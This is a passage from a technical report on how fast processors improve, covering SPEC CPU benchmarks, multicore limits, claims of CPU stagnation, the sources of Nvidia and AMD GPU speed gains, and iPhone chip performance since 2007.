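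Estimates for recent years agree more closely. The 2019 edition of the textbook put growth since 2015 at only 3.5% a year, a doubling every 20 years. People still quote that figure, but it rested on about two years of results, and the new edition replaces it with 9%. The Shape of Code's estimate is similar, at 10.5%, and *KHARMA* (2024), a work on astrophysics software, derives 8.7% a year since 2008 from another benchmark, PassMark. At these rates, single-thread performance doubles about every seven or eight years, so growth has slowed but not ended.

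The 2017 suite's results come mostly from servers, although The Shape of Code describes its systems as roughly desktop computers. Fewer than 100 of the 9,161 results in its earlier analysis were for desktop families such as Intel's Core and AMD's Ryzen. The growth rate it reports may therefore not apply to a home computer.

Desktop chips have improved in uneven steps. Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* found that Intel's Core Ultra 9 285K of 2024 was only 20% faster on a single core than the i9-12900K of 2021, a gain of 6.3% a year. If growth stayed that slow for long enough, it would count as the end of the trend. But the 12900K was 54% faster than an earlier i9, probably the 10900K of 2020. If so, growth from 2020 to 2024 was about 15% a year. The 12900K was Intel's first desktop chip on a manufacturing process that had arrived years late, so it delivered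 several years of improvement at once and made the following years look worse.

### What a new benchmark does to the trend

SPEC replaces its programs every few years, because computers become too fast for them and compiler writers learn to optimise for them. Scores from different versions can't be compared directly, so anyone who wants a long series has to link them using computers that ran both versions.

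The conversion can change the growth rate. For the step from the 2006 to the 2017 suite, The Shape of Code used 780 systems with both scores and obtained

2017 score = 0.15 × (2006 score)^0.94

Because the exponent is below one, a system that doubled its score on the old suite gained only 92% on the new one. Flamm's figure of 17% annual growth for 2005 to 2016 becomes 16%. The correction is small, but a series from 1989 to today needs several.

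The latest break in the series came in May 2026 with SPEC CPU 2026. According to SPEC (2026), it has 52 tests instead of 43 and more than twice as much source code, and its most memory-intensive tests need 64 GB instead of 16 GB. Most of the programs are new. They include a Python interpreter, a neural translation system and the chess engine that jia.je analysed.

In the first tests, scores on the new suite were about half those on the old one. ServeTheHome's *SPEC Consortium Releases SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suite* ran both suites on three computers with Intel, AMD and Nvidia processors. With one copy of each program running, the integer scores were 55% to 58% of the 2017 scores. SPEC also switched to a much newer reference machine, which lowers the scores, so the drop does not mean that the chips do badly on modern software.

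SPEC has published no conversion factor, and three computers are too few to calculate one. For integer work the choice of computer would make little difference, since the highest ratio is only about 5% above the lowest. In the floating-point tests the ratio was 54% for the Intel system and 46% for Nvidia's, so results converted with these two ratios would differ by 17%, or almost two years of progress at the present rate.

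The new suite also makes single-thread performance harder to find. SPEC has added more parallel code to its integer "speed" tests, which time one program at a time, so that the tests can use many cores. As a result, their scores no longer show how fast one core is. The best substitute is a score from the other mode, "rate", run with a single copy of each program, but few companies submit such results.

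Software can change the new scores by as much as a year of hardware progress does. ServeTheHome measured 5.5 for the fastest core in Nvidia's GB10 chip, and Arm, which designed the core, submitted 5.97 for the same chip to SPEC. The 8.5% difference probably comes from the compiler and its settings. In jia.je's chess test, a newer version of the same compiler cut the run time from 77 to 49 seconds without any new instructions.

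SPEC's versions of the programs also differ from the originals. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) compared 23 of them with the originals on one server chip. Most ran about as fast or up to 44% faster, mainly because SPEC had removed delays from reading and writing files. The chess engine and an image compressor ran clearly slower because SPEC had removed code hand-tuned for particular processors. A long SPEC series is still the best record of CPU speed, but differences of one or two percentage points a year are within its margin of error.

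### Throughput and the number of cores

Until the end of the 1990s, processors typically had a single core. According to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), when projections showed that ordinary cooling could not cope with ever faster single cores, designers used the additional transistors to add more cores instead.

Server CPUs have added the most cores. AMD's largest had 32 in 2017, 96 in 2022 and 192 in 2024. The EPYC 9996, which appears in SPEC's 2026 results, has 256. That is eight times as many as in 2017, or a doubling every three years.

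Adding cores raises throughput less than proportionally, because the cores share the chip's power and memory. AMD's 16-core server chip of 2019 had a base clock of 3.0 GHz and the 64-core version ran at 2.0 GHz, so four times as many cores provided only 2.7 times as many cycles per second. The throughput of the largest chips has still risen quickly. In the integer rate tests of the 2026 suite, a server with two 96-core EPYC 9654 chips from 2022 scores 655, and one with two 192-core EPYC 9965 chips from 2024 scores 1,270. Throughput almost doubled entirely because of the extra cores, since the score per core fell slightly.

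Throughput has grown more slowly in desktop chips. Flamm estimates that it rose about 25% a year in Intel's models from 2005 to 2016, while single-task speed rose 17% a year. AMD's top desktop model later stayed at 16 cores for three generations. In Digital Trends' multi-core test, the 7950X of 2022 was 36% faster than the 5950X of 2020, but the 9950X of 2024 was only 15% faster than the 7950X.

Amdahl's law describes how much a single program gains from more cores. If a share p of the work can run in parallel on n cores and the rest has to run on one, then

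speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

If a program takes 100 seconds on one core and 90% of the work can run in parallel, 16 cores reduce the parallel part from 90 seconds to 5.6, but the other 10 seconds remain.

| Cores | Run time, 90% parallel | Run time, 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 s | 100 s |
| 16 | 15.6 s | 7.2 s |
| 192 | 10.5 s | 1.5 s |

Going from 16 to 192 cores makes the first program only 1.5 times as fast, but the second almost five times as fast. The first program can't run in less than 10 seconds, however many cores it uses. On the 192-core chip, it would gain more from doubling the speed of the cores than from adding a thousand more.

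In SPEC's integer speed tests, where one program can use many cores, a Dell server with one 256-core EPYC 9996 scored 10.6. A similar server with two of these chips scored at most 10.8, so the extra 256 cores raised the score by only about 2%.

Data centres can avoid this limit because much of their work consists of separate tasks, such as answering requests from different users. According to SemiAnalysis, this is why multi-core CPUs suited data centres so well. A home computer rarely has 16 demanding tasks to do at once, so its owner benefits more from faster cores than from additional ones.

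### The argument that CPUs have stagnated

In 2023 Database Architects argued that server CPUs had stagnated, because cores had become slightly more expensive since 2017 and, even allowing for faster cores, a dollar bought little more performance than before.

The blog's figures also allow a rough estimate of each chip's throughput, found by multiplying cores, clock speed and work per cycle. AMD's largest single-socket chip of late 2022 had 5.7 times the throughput of its 2017 equivalent, a doubling every 2.2 years. But the price rose from $2,100 to $10,625, so performance per dollar was only 12% higher. For 32-core chips, performance per dollar doubled between the 2017 and 2022 models, because throughput rose 2.6-fold while the price rose only 30%.

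Readers objected that the comparison ignored inflation and the lower running costs of newer cores, which use less energy. Both objections are fair, and the blog added an inflation-adjusted chart. Another reader pointed to Ampere, a newer competitor that makes Arm-based server chips with up to 192 cores.

The throughput of the largest chips has kept pace with Moore's law, but performance per dollar has not. *Cloudspecs* (Steinert, Kuschewski and Leis, 2026) examined ten years of Amazon's cloud servers. The largest number of cores in a server for compute-heavy work rose from 18 to 192, but SPEC performance per dollar only about tripled, and two database tests improved by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Doubling every two years would have meant a factor of 32. Because cloud prices include Amazon's profit margin, the paper also checked the list prices of AMD's server CPUs from 2017 to 2025 and found that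 performance per dollar improved by a factor of 1.7. At that rate it takes more than ten years to double, so by this measure the trend has ended.

### Did weak competition slow desktop CPUs?

Some people blame weak competition rather than physics for the slow progress of CPUs in the 2010s. Intel had little competition in fast desktop CPUs from about 2011, when a new AMD design disappointed, until AMD introduced Ryzen in 2017. Intel's mainstream models had stayed at four cores for about a decade. Ryzen offered eight, and Intel moved to six and then eight within two years. That timing strongly suggests Intel could have sold chips with more cores earlier.

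Competition also seems to affect how much performance buyers get for their money. In Steinert and colleagues' data, performance per dollar would have roughly doubled instead of tripled without Graviton, the Arm-based processor that Amazon designed for its own servers.

The case that weak competition slowed CPU progress is much weaker for single-thread performance. Clock speeds stalled in 2003 and 2004, when Intel faced strong competition from AMD, whose chips were among the fastest in the world. Flamm also finds that Intel's performance growth barely changed during the years of weak competition, going from 17.1% a year up to 2012 to 16.9% from 2013 to 2016. Hennessy and colleagues show growth halving after 2011, but they attribute this partly to the limits of parallel software.

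Intel introduced a new manufacturing process about every two years until 2014, but the next one took almost five years. TSMC was making phone chips with a comparable process by 2018, so physics did not make Intel's delay inevitable. The delay was an engineering failure rather than a deliberate slowdown, though a stronger rival might have used it to take customers from Intel sooner.

Weak competition cannot explain most of the fall in single-thread growth from 50% to 10% a year. Intel now faces AMD, Apple and several makers of Arm-based chips, yet growth is still only about 10%. If Intel's complacency had been the main cause of the slowdown, at least one rival should have pulled far ahead by now. But in ServeTheHome's single-copy tests, the Arm core in Nvidia's chip was only about 10% faster than AMD's, and AMD's and Intel's were nearly equal. Weak competition probably does explain why desktop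 chips had four cores for so long, and it may have reduced single-thread growth by a few percentage points a year.

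## How fast do GPUs improve, and where do the gains come from?

The peak speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs has doubled about every year and a half since 2007, which is faster than the pace of Moore's law. But much of that growth came from one-time changes, such as adding circuits for matrix multiplication. For the same kind of arithmetic on the same area of silicon, speed has doubled about every 2.2 years since 2017, and denser transistors account for most of the increase.

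GPUs have improved faster than CPUs because designers can use extra transistors to add arithmetic units, while extra transistors do much less to speed up a single CPU core.

### Eighteen years of datacentre GPUs

The most detailed record comes from researchers at MIT. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, collected data on 102 models, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They took most technical figures from Nvidia's own documents, turned to online databases where those fell short, and inferred some values for the newest chips. They then fitted an exponential curve to each measure:

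value = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year and α sets the starting level. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which ordinary regression can estimate. The doubling time is ln 2 / β.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 peak | 62.3% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 peak | 51.4% | 1.67 years |
| FP64 peak, GPUs with many FP64 units | 40.1% | 2.05 years |
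| FP64 peak, GPUs with few FP64 units | 20.1% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.41 years |

The number after "FP" is the number of bits in each floating-point number, and bandwidth is how much data the GPU can read from its memory each second. The fit counts every model equally. The fastest GPU of each year improved a little faster than the overall trend, with FP16 speed doubling every 1.32 years.

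Two hardware additions raise the FP16 figure. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the researchers used the FP32 rate for older models. From 2017 they used the rate of the tensor cores, units that do only matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI. They say the two additions made FP16 roughly ten times faster. Growth of 62.3% a year over 18 years multiplies speed by about 6,100. Without the tenfold gain, the factor would be about 610, or 43% a year. By this rough correction, speed still doubled about every two years, close to Moore's pace.

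The research group Epoch AI found lower growth rates, 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32. It covered 170 devices from several makers and fitted tensor cores separately from ordinary units. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two kinds of unit belong in one series because they compete for the same space on the chip. A combined series is reasonable for measuring how much AI buyers have gained, but separate series are better for judging how fast an existing kind of unit improves, because they don't count the arrival of tensor cores as growth.

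Memory has improved at less than half the rate of FP16 arithmetic, even though Nvidia adopted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2016. HBM stacks memory dies and connects them to the processor through a very wide interface. Bandwidth jumped from at most 333 GB/s in the previous generation to 732 GB/s, although the first HBM models held only 16 GB, half as much as the largest earlier model. Since then, the bandwidth of HBM models has grown by 26.8% a year, doubling every 2.9 years.

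### What peak figures leave out

Peak FLOP/s is the rate a GPU would reach with its units fully busy and its clock at its highest speed. A GPU can hold that speed only briefly before it exceeds its power limit and slows down.

Slow memory can also leave the arithmetic units idle. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists a peak of 21 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s) in FP16 and a memory bandwidth of 720 GB/s for the P100 of 2016. The P100 could therefore do 29 operations in the time it took to read one byte. Its successor, the V100, had 120 TFLOP/s and 900 GB/s, or 133 operations per byte. A program that does fewer than 133 operations on each byte it reads from memory can't reach the V100's peak.

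Language models often fall far below it when they generate text. In a lecture in Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally explained that the model has to read all its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. For a single user, it uses each weight in just one multiplication (Dally, 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*). Take a model with 100 billion weights of one byte each on Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, which reads 19.2 TB/s and has a peak of 17,500 TFLOP/s in FP8:

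reading the weights: 100 GB ÷ 19.2 TB/s = 5.2 milliseconds

arithmetic: 200 billion operations ÷ 17,500 TFLOP/s = 0.011 milliseconds

The tensor cores would be busy about 0.2% of the time. Doubling their speed would make almost no difference to this user, while doubling the bandwidth would nearly halve the wait. Operators serve many users together so that the GPU can use each weight several times after reading it once, but each user then gets tokens more slowly.

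Software can also make a GPU faster without raising its peak performance. Dally reported that Nvidia's H100 became 2.5 to 3 times faster on the MLPerf benchmark in the six months after its first results, because engineers tuned the code.

A GPU's peak speed can improve much more than its measured speed. The RTX 3080 of 2020 has 8,704 FP32 units and the RTX 2080 of 2018 has 2,944. Both have a boost clock of 1,710 MHz, so the 3080's peak speed is 296% of the 2080's. Its speed in games is only about 165% of the 2080's, though this varies with resolution. Over 14 games, TechSpot measured 149% at 1440p and 171% at the more demanding 4K.

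Part of the gap comes from what Nvidia counted as an FP32 unit. The older RTX 2080 has separate circuits for integer arithmetic, which games need for tasks such as calculating memory addresses. In the RTX 3080, half of the FP32 units share their circuits with integer work, as HEXUS's *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080* explains. If a game does 30 integer operations for every 100 FP32 operations, the old design runs the two kinds side by side and needs 100 steps. The new one spreads all 130 operations over two equal paths and needs 65 steps, so each processing block is 1.54 times as fast rather than twice as fast. The RTX 3080 has 68 of these blocks and the RTX 2080 has 46, so the expected gain is a factor of 2.3 instead of 3.

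Memory probably explains much of the rest. The newer card has 70% more bandwidth, almost the same as its 71% gain at 4K. TechSpot also points out that the geometry work in each frame is the same at 1440p and 4K, so a game running at 1440p makes less use of the extra FP32 units.

Measured results can also be misleading. In the game *Doom Eternal*, the RTX 3080 was 115% faster than the RTX 2080 with the largest textures, which needed 9 GB of memory, more than the RTX 2080's 8 GB. With textures that fitted on both cards, the lead fell to 70%.

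### Huang's law and the thousandfold gain

Huang's law, named after Jensen Huang, is the claim that AI chips improve faster than Moore's law. It is as loosely defined as Moore's law. In 2020 the journalist Christopher Mims wrote that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years, according to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*. In the MIT results, FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years, which supports that version.

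Nvidia's own figures show much faster improvement. At a trade fair in 2024, the company compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 TFLOP/s in FP16, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year. The shorter number format accounts for a factor of 4, sparsity, which skips zeros, for 2, and a second large die for another 2. Without these, the gain is about 66-fold, which still includes the gain from adding tensor cores.

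Dally broke down a similar gain in AI inference, which means running a trained model. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) starts with the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Can it happen again? |
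|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | ×16 | ×32 | Few steps left |
| Complex instructions, including tensor cores | ×12.5 | ×12.5 | No, mostly used up |
| Manufacturing process | ×2.5 | ×3 | Yes, but more slowly |
| Sparsity | ×2 | ×2 | Largely one-time |
| Second large die | none | ×2 | Only by using more silicon |
| Product | ×1,000 | ×4,800 | |

Because the factors multiply, their shares must be compared on a logarithmic scale. The process contributed ln 2.5 / ln 1,000, or 13%, of each gain. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of the talk, also attributes only a factor of 2.5 to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm.

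Shorter number formats made the largest contribution. Binary multiplication, like long multiplication, multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so halving the bits cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally credits the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 bits with a factor of 4 each. Peak speed usually rises less, because halving the bits only halves the energy needed to move a number. The A100's peak rate doubles with each halving, from 156 trillion operations per second at 32 bits to 312 at 16 bits, 624 at 8 bits and 1,248 at 4 bits, according to slides from a 2022 ACM talk.

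A shorter number is also less precise. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's version of FP4 gives each group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. This adds half a bit per number, bringing the total to 4.5 bits. Engineers can also cut off rare extreme values so the 16 available values lie closer together where most of the numbers are. Dally says this makes four bits almost as accurate as six would otherwise be.

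Complex instructions save energy because each one does more arithmetic. Dally gives energy figures for an old 45 nm process, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its data takes about 30 picojoules, but a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. A tensor core instruction has the same overhead but does 128 operations, which together take 110 picojoules.

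one multiplication and addition: (30 + 1.5) / 2 = 15.8 picojoules per operation

tensor core: (30 + 110) / 128 = 1.1 picojoules per operation

That is a 14-fold saving, close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown. It can't happen again, because the overhead in current GPUs is only about 11%, and removing all of it would reduce the energy per operation by at most that much.

Sparsity works because many weights in a neural network are close to zero. Developers set at least the two smallest weights in every group of four to zero, then retrain the network to recover its accuracy. The GPU skips the zeros and can do the work in half the time. Models not prepared this way gain nothing, so Del Sozzo and colleagues report growth with and without sparsity. Including it adds about ten percentage points to the annual growth rate.

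### How much credit does manufacturing deserve?

Dally's breakdown probably understates the role of manufacturing. He judged the process by performance per watt, which makes sense for a chip limited by heat. But a better process also fits more transistors into the same area. Nvidia's K40, from the same generation as the K20X, had 7.1 billion transistors on 551 mm², according to Wccftech, or 12.9 million per mm². The A100 of 2020 had five times that density, and the H100 was made on an even newer process. Tensor cores need many transistors, so part of the gain that Dally credits to instructions also depended on manufacturing.

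The factors are approximate in other ways. If all of them except the second die were energy savings, the B200 would be about 2,400 times as efficient as the K20X, but Dally gives a figure of 1,250 in his slides. Since performance rose about 5,000-fold, power per GPU must have risen about fourfold.

Higher clock speeds have also made GPUs faster. According to Exxact, a supplier of computing hardware, the K40 had 2,880 FP32 units running at up to 875 MHz, and the V100 had 5,120 at 1,455 MHz. The number of units rose 1.78-fold and the clock speed 1.66-fold, so higher clocks contributed almost half of the threefold gain in FP32 speed on a logarithmic scale. GPU clocks could keep rising long after CPU clocks stalled because they started much lower, but the gap between them is smaller now. AMD's main AI GPU of 2026, the MI455X, runs at up to 2,400 MHz, and higher clocks would add to its already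 very high power use.

GPUs have also gained performance by using more power. The C870 of 2007 was rated at 171 watts, and the B300 is rated at 1,100. Makers can keep raising power only while customers can supply the electricity and remove the heat.

Del Sozzo and colleagues instead object that Huang's law follows a handful of chips and treats a four-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one. They call mixing formats this way questionable even for describing past progress, and consider it plainly wrong for forecasting because formats can't keep getting shorter. The law's growth rate is 65 percentage points above the highest they found.

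The step from the H100 to the B200 supports their criticism. Peak speed rose fivefold in about two years, from 4,000 to 20,000 trillion operations per second. Switching from FP8 to FP4 doubled the speed, and adding a second die doubled it again. The remaining gain was 25%, or about 12% a year.

Dally partly agrees. In the Singapore lecture he said that the real gain since 2012 was closer to 2,500-fold, because the B200 has two dies, and that some of the easy improvements were gone. He still expects several more doublings from number formats, because designers can use fewer than four bits per value, and can even average less than one bit by giving common values short codes. Such codes reduce the amount of data to store and move, but they don't remove the multiplication, so they are unlikely to deliver the fourfold savings of the earlier steps.

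### Growth at a fixed format and a fixed area

Comparing FP16 tensor-core performance per square millimetre, without sparsity, removes most of the one-time gains. The V100 of 2017 is a good starting point because it was the first Nvidia GPU with tensor cores. It delivered 120 TFLOP/s from 815 mm². Rubin delivers 4,000 TFLOP/s from two dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*.

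ratio = (4,000 / 1,600) ÷ (120 / 815) = 17

doubling time = 9 years × ln 2 / ln 17 = 2.2 years

TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists the V100's density as 25.9 million transistors per mm². Rubin has 336 billion transistors on 1,600 mm², or 210 million per mm².

| Comparison | Peak speed per mm² | Transistor density |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 tensor cores, V100 to A100 (2017–2020) | ×2.6, or 37% a year | ×2.5, or 36% a year |
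| FP16 tensor cores, A100 to Rubin (2020–2026) | ×6.6, or 37% a year | ×3.2, or 21% a year |
| FP16 tensor cores, V100 to Rubin (2017–2026) | ×17, or 37% a year | ×8.1, or 26% a year |
| Ordinary FP32 units, P100 to Rubin (2016–2026) | ×4.7, or 17% a year | ×8.4, or 24% a year |

Over the nine years, transistor density explains about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Up to 2020, it explains nearly all of the growth. After that, manufacturing improvements raised density more slowly, but designers doubled the FP16 speed they got from each transistor, so the overall growth rate stayed the same.

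Rubin's density is somewhat uncertain because its transistor count may include two small input/output dies that the 1,600 mm² leaves out, and each main die could be slightly larger than 800 mm². The result would hardly change at the maximum printable size of 858 mm² per die, with speed per area growing by 36% a year and density by 25%.

Higher power use probably contributed to the gains as well. The V100 used up to 300 watts, or 0.37 watts per mm², while the B300 uses about 0.7 watts per mm² across its two large dies. Better cooling has allowed designers to use more power per square millimetre, so some of the improvement that looks like better design comes from using more electricity.

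Ordinary FP32 units, which do more than multiply matrices, have improved much less. Their speed per area rose by 17% a year, more slowly than transistor density. Rubin delivers only about 56% as much ordinary FP32 speed per transistor as the P100 did, because its designers used the additional transistors mainly for tensor cores and on-chip memory. For programs that can't use tensor cores, speed per area has therefore doubled only every 4.5 years.

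### The chips of 2026

Nvidia announced Rubin in January 2026, and AMD presented the MI455X later that year. Both are far faster with low-precision number formats than with high-precision ones.

| Peak without sparsity, TFLOP/s | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 35,000 | 40,300 |
| FP8 | 17,500 | 20,100 |
| FP16 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| FP64 | 33 | 5 |
| Transistors (billion) | 336 | 320 |
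| Memory (GB) | 288 | 432 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 19.2 | 23.3 |

The arithmetic rates come from Nvidia and AMD. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin lists a bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s, which is higher than the figure on its product page.

Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, assumes sparsity, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* points out. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reported that Rubin was five times as fast as its predecessor, Blackwell, but it compared Rubin's figure with a Blackwell figure of 10,000 that doesn't assume sparsity. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast when both figures assume sparsity and 3.5 times as fast when neither does.

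FP16 is also becoming a worse guide to AI performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues left out FP8 and FP4 on the grounds that halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so the FP16 trend would cover them. But FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as FP16 in Rubin and four times as fast in the MI455X. Rubin is 3.9 times as fast as the B300 in FP8, but only about 1.8 times as fast in FP16. FP8 speed per unit area has grown by about 45% a year since the H100 of 2022, somewhat faster than FP16. However, four years is a short period, and almost all of the gain came with Rubin.

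AMD's gains follow the same pattern. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* (2026), the MI455X has 72% more transistors than the MI355X of 2025, four times the speed in FP4 and FP8, and about twice the speed in most other formats. The extra transistors alone can't explain a fourfold gain. AMD also redesigned the cores and gave short formats a larger share of the chip. The MI355X used up to 1,400 watts, and ServeTheHome expects the MI455X to use more than 2,000.

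ServeTheHome also describes the MI455X as a rare case in which memory bandwidth grew faster than computing speed. Bandwidth rose 2.9-fold, more than FP16 speed did, but not more than FP8 or FP4 speed.

Comparing such chips by area is becoming harder. According to Tom's Hardware, the MI455X has eight computing dies stacked on two larger ones that contain cache and connections. Dividing its speed by the area of the package would count two layers of silicon as one, while dividing by the total area of all the dies would mix a 2 nm process with older ones.

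### FP64 and the choice behind the trend

Scientists use FP64 for work such as climate and materials simulations, where small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI rarely needs it. FP64 speed in Nvidia's fastest GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell.

Nvidia's peak FP64 performance fell from 5.3 TFLOP/s on the P100 to about 1.25 on the B300 nine years later. Even the K40, which is older than the P100, reached 1.68. The B300 figure follows from Del Sozzo and colleagues' calculation that AMD's MI355X is 63 times as fast at FP64 as Nvidia's best GPU of 2025. The MI355X has an FP64 peak of 78.6 TFLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces MI350X and MI355X AI GPUs*.

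Rubin has brought some of this speed back. At 33 FP64 TFLOP/s it is 6.2 times as fast as the P100, a gain of 20% a year over ten years. Per square millimetre the gain is only 9% a year, about the same as for a single CPU core. Wccftech also lists 200 TFLOP/s for FP64 matrix multiplication on Rubin. That figure probably relies on software that combines several lower-precision operations into one precise result, so it doesn't apply to FP64 work in general.

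AMD has moved in the opposite direction with its main AI chip, the MI455X, whose FP64 peak of 5 TFLOP/s is 94% below that of the MI355X. For scientists, AMD offers a sister model, the MI430X, with 288 TFLOP/s in FP64 but only 9,200 in FP4. It is 58 times as fast as the MI455X in FP64 but less than a quarter as fast in FP4. The two chips belong to the same generation, so the difference comes mainly from how AMD divided up the silicon. FP64 performance could have kept pace with Moore's law if chipmakers had wanted it to, and part of the rapid growth in short-format performance came from reusing chip area that had been devoted to FP64.

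## Have phone chips improved faster than desktop chips?

Phone CPUs improved much faster than desktop CPUs until about 2020 and have improved only slightly faster since. The speed of a single iPhone core doubled between 2020 and 2026, a gain of about 12% a year, compared with roughly 10% for desktop and server cores. Phone GPUs have kept improving by about 30% a year.

### The iPhone since 2007

The longest series comes from the Japanese site PC Watch, which used Geekbench scores to compare iPhone CPUs from the first model of 2007 to the iPhone 16 of 2024. TechRadar's *Next-gen iPhone CPU could be 500x more powerful* (2025) reports the result, a 384.9-fold improvement in 17 years:

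annual growth = 384.9^(1/17) − 1 = 42%

That is a doubling every two years, the same pace as Moore's 1975 forecast. The recent scores in the series are multi-core, so they measure throughput and include the gain from using six cores instead of one.

Most of the growth came before 2021. In the same series, the iPhone 13 Pro Max of 2021 scored about 5,700 and the iPhone 16 Pro of 2024 about 8,500, a gain of only 14% a year. Growth before 2021 must have averaged about 49% a year.

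Growth in single-core speed slowed as well. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, charted the yearly gains from the A7 of 2013 to the A15 of 2021. According to 9to5Mac's *iPhone performance shows diminishing returns, but still impressive progress*, the gains shrank from the A9 onwards, to 10% with the A15. Over the whole period, speed rose by an average of 133% every four years, or 24% a year. From the iPhone X of 2017 to the iPhone 13 of 2021, it rose by 91%, or 18% a year.

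Scores from other sources extend the record to 2026. Each row of this table uses a single major version of Geekbench.

| Apple chips | Period | Single-core gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A8 to A10 | 2014–2016 | ×2.35 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| A10 to A14 | 2016–2020 | ×2.04 | 20% | 3.9 years |
| A14 to A19 | 2020–2025 | ×1.66 | 11% | 6.8 years |
| A18 Pro to A20 Pro | 2024–2026 | ×1.40 | 18% | 4.1 years |

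The A8 score comes from EveryMac, a database of Apple devices, and the A10, A14 and A19 scores come from Notebookcheck's *Comparison of smartphone and tablet processor performance*. The last row uses La Rocco's tests in *Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 im Benchmark*, where the A20 Pro was 21% faster than the A19 Pro.

A single year's gain is weak evidence of the trend. The A8 was such a small step that Arment (2014), in *iPhone Geekbench scores by CPU*, wondered whether "the party might be ending" for phone CPUs, but speed then more than doubled over the next two chips. When the A15 arrived in 2021, SemiAnalysis wrote that Apple's gains had slowed after a decade of yearly redesigns. Notebookcheck's scores rose by only 9% with each of the A15 and A16, but by 14% with each of the next two Pro chips. The dip was partly a choice, because Apple had concentrated on performance per watt (Jani,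 2021, *Apple A15 Extends Battery Life*).

Tests of the same chip can also give different results. Six Colors measured a 3% single-core gain for the A19 Pro in early tests, while La Rocco's scores imply 15%.

### Why the early gains were so large

The first iPhone was slow even for its time. Apple ran its 620 MHz processor at only 412 MHz to save battery power, according to BGR's *Ranking 13 Of The Most Powerful Smartphone Processors From Worst To Best*. The A18 Pro runs at up to 4.04 GHz, which is 9.8 times as fast. Its six cores together score about 2.5 times as much as one core alone. Dividing the 385-fold gain by these two factors gives a rough estimate of how much more work a core does in each cycle:

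385 / (9.8 × 2.5) = 16

Phone designers could achieve this by adopting methods that desktop designers had already developed. The core in the first iPhone started at most one instruction per cycle, in the order the program listed them. Desktop CPUs had been starting several at once, and out of order, since the 1990s. When Apple called the design of its A7 "desktop-class" in 2013, many people dismissed the claim, according to AnandTech's *Apple Announces The Apple Silicon M1*. From 2015 to 2020, by AnandTech's figures, Apple raised single-thread performance by 198% (24% a year) and Intel by about 28% (5% a year). By the end, Apple's phone core had overtaken Intel's best.

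Adding cores also raised phone chips' throughput quickly. Android Authority's *How far we've come* (2015) describes how Android phones went from older Qualcomm designs to quad-core and then eight-core chips within two to three years. Many eight-core chips combined fast cores with small ones that save power on light tasks. Apple focused on faster cores instead, so by 2015 it led in single-core speed while the best Android phones led in multi-core speed.

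Phone chips also began to get new manufacturing processes first. The A14 was the first 5 nm chip on the market, according to AnandTech's *Dominating Mobile Performance*, and the A17 Pro was the first 3 nm phone chip. Intel struggled with its delayed process for much of this time, so phone designers had better transistors as well as more room for improvement.

Phone makers can't repeat most of these gains. Apple has used six CPU cores since 2017, and its chips already use the newest processes. Clock speed has therefore become more important. From the A10 to the A14, the top clock rose from 2.34 to 3.1 GHz, which accounts for about 40% of the single-core gain on a logarithmic scale. From the A14 to the A19, it rose to 4.26 GHz, which accounts for more than 60%. The A20 Pro reaches 4.93 GHz, and three quarters of its gain over the A19 Pro comes from the higher clock. The fastest desktop chips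 reach about 6 GHz only in short bursts, so phone chips have little room left before they reach the same limit. They also have much less power to work with.

### A few watts and no fan

A phone can give off only a few watts of heat for long periods without becoming uncomfortable to hold. *A-Series Generational Gains*, a hobbyist's set of charts, assumes about 5 watts for an iPhone, while a fast desktop CPU can draw more than 200 watts. The battery also limits how much power a phone can use. PhoneArena's *CPU on the current iPhone line performs 385 times better* lists the iPhone 16 Pro Max's battery at 4,685 mAh, or about 18 watt-hours. That would last 3.6 hours if the whole phone drew 5 watts, and less than an hour at 20 watts.

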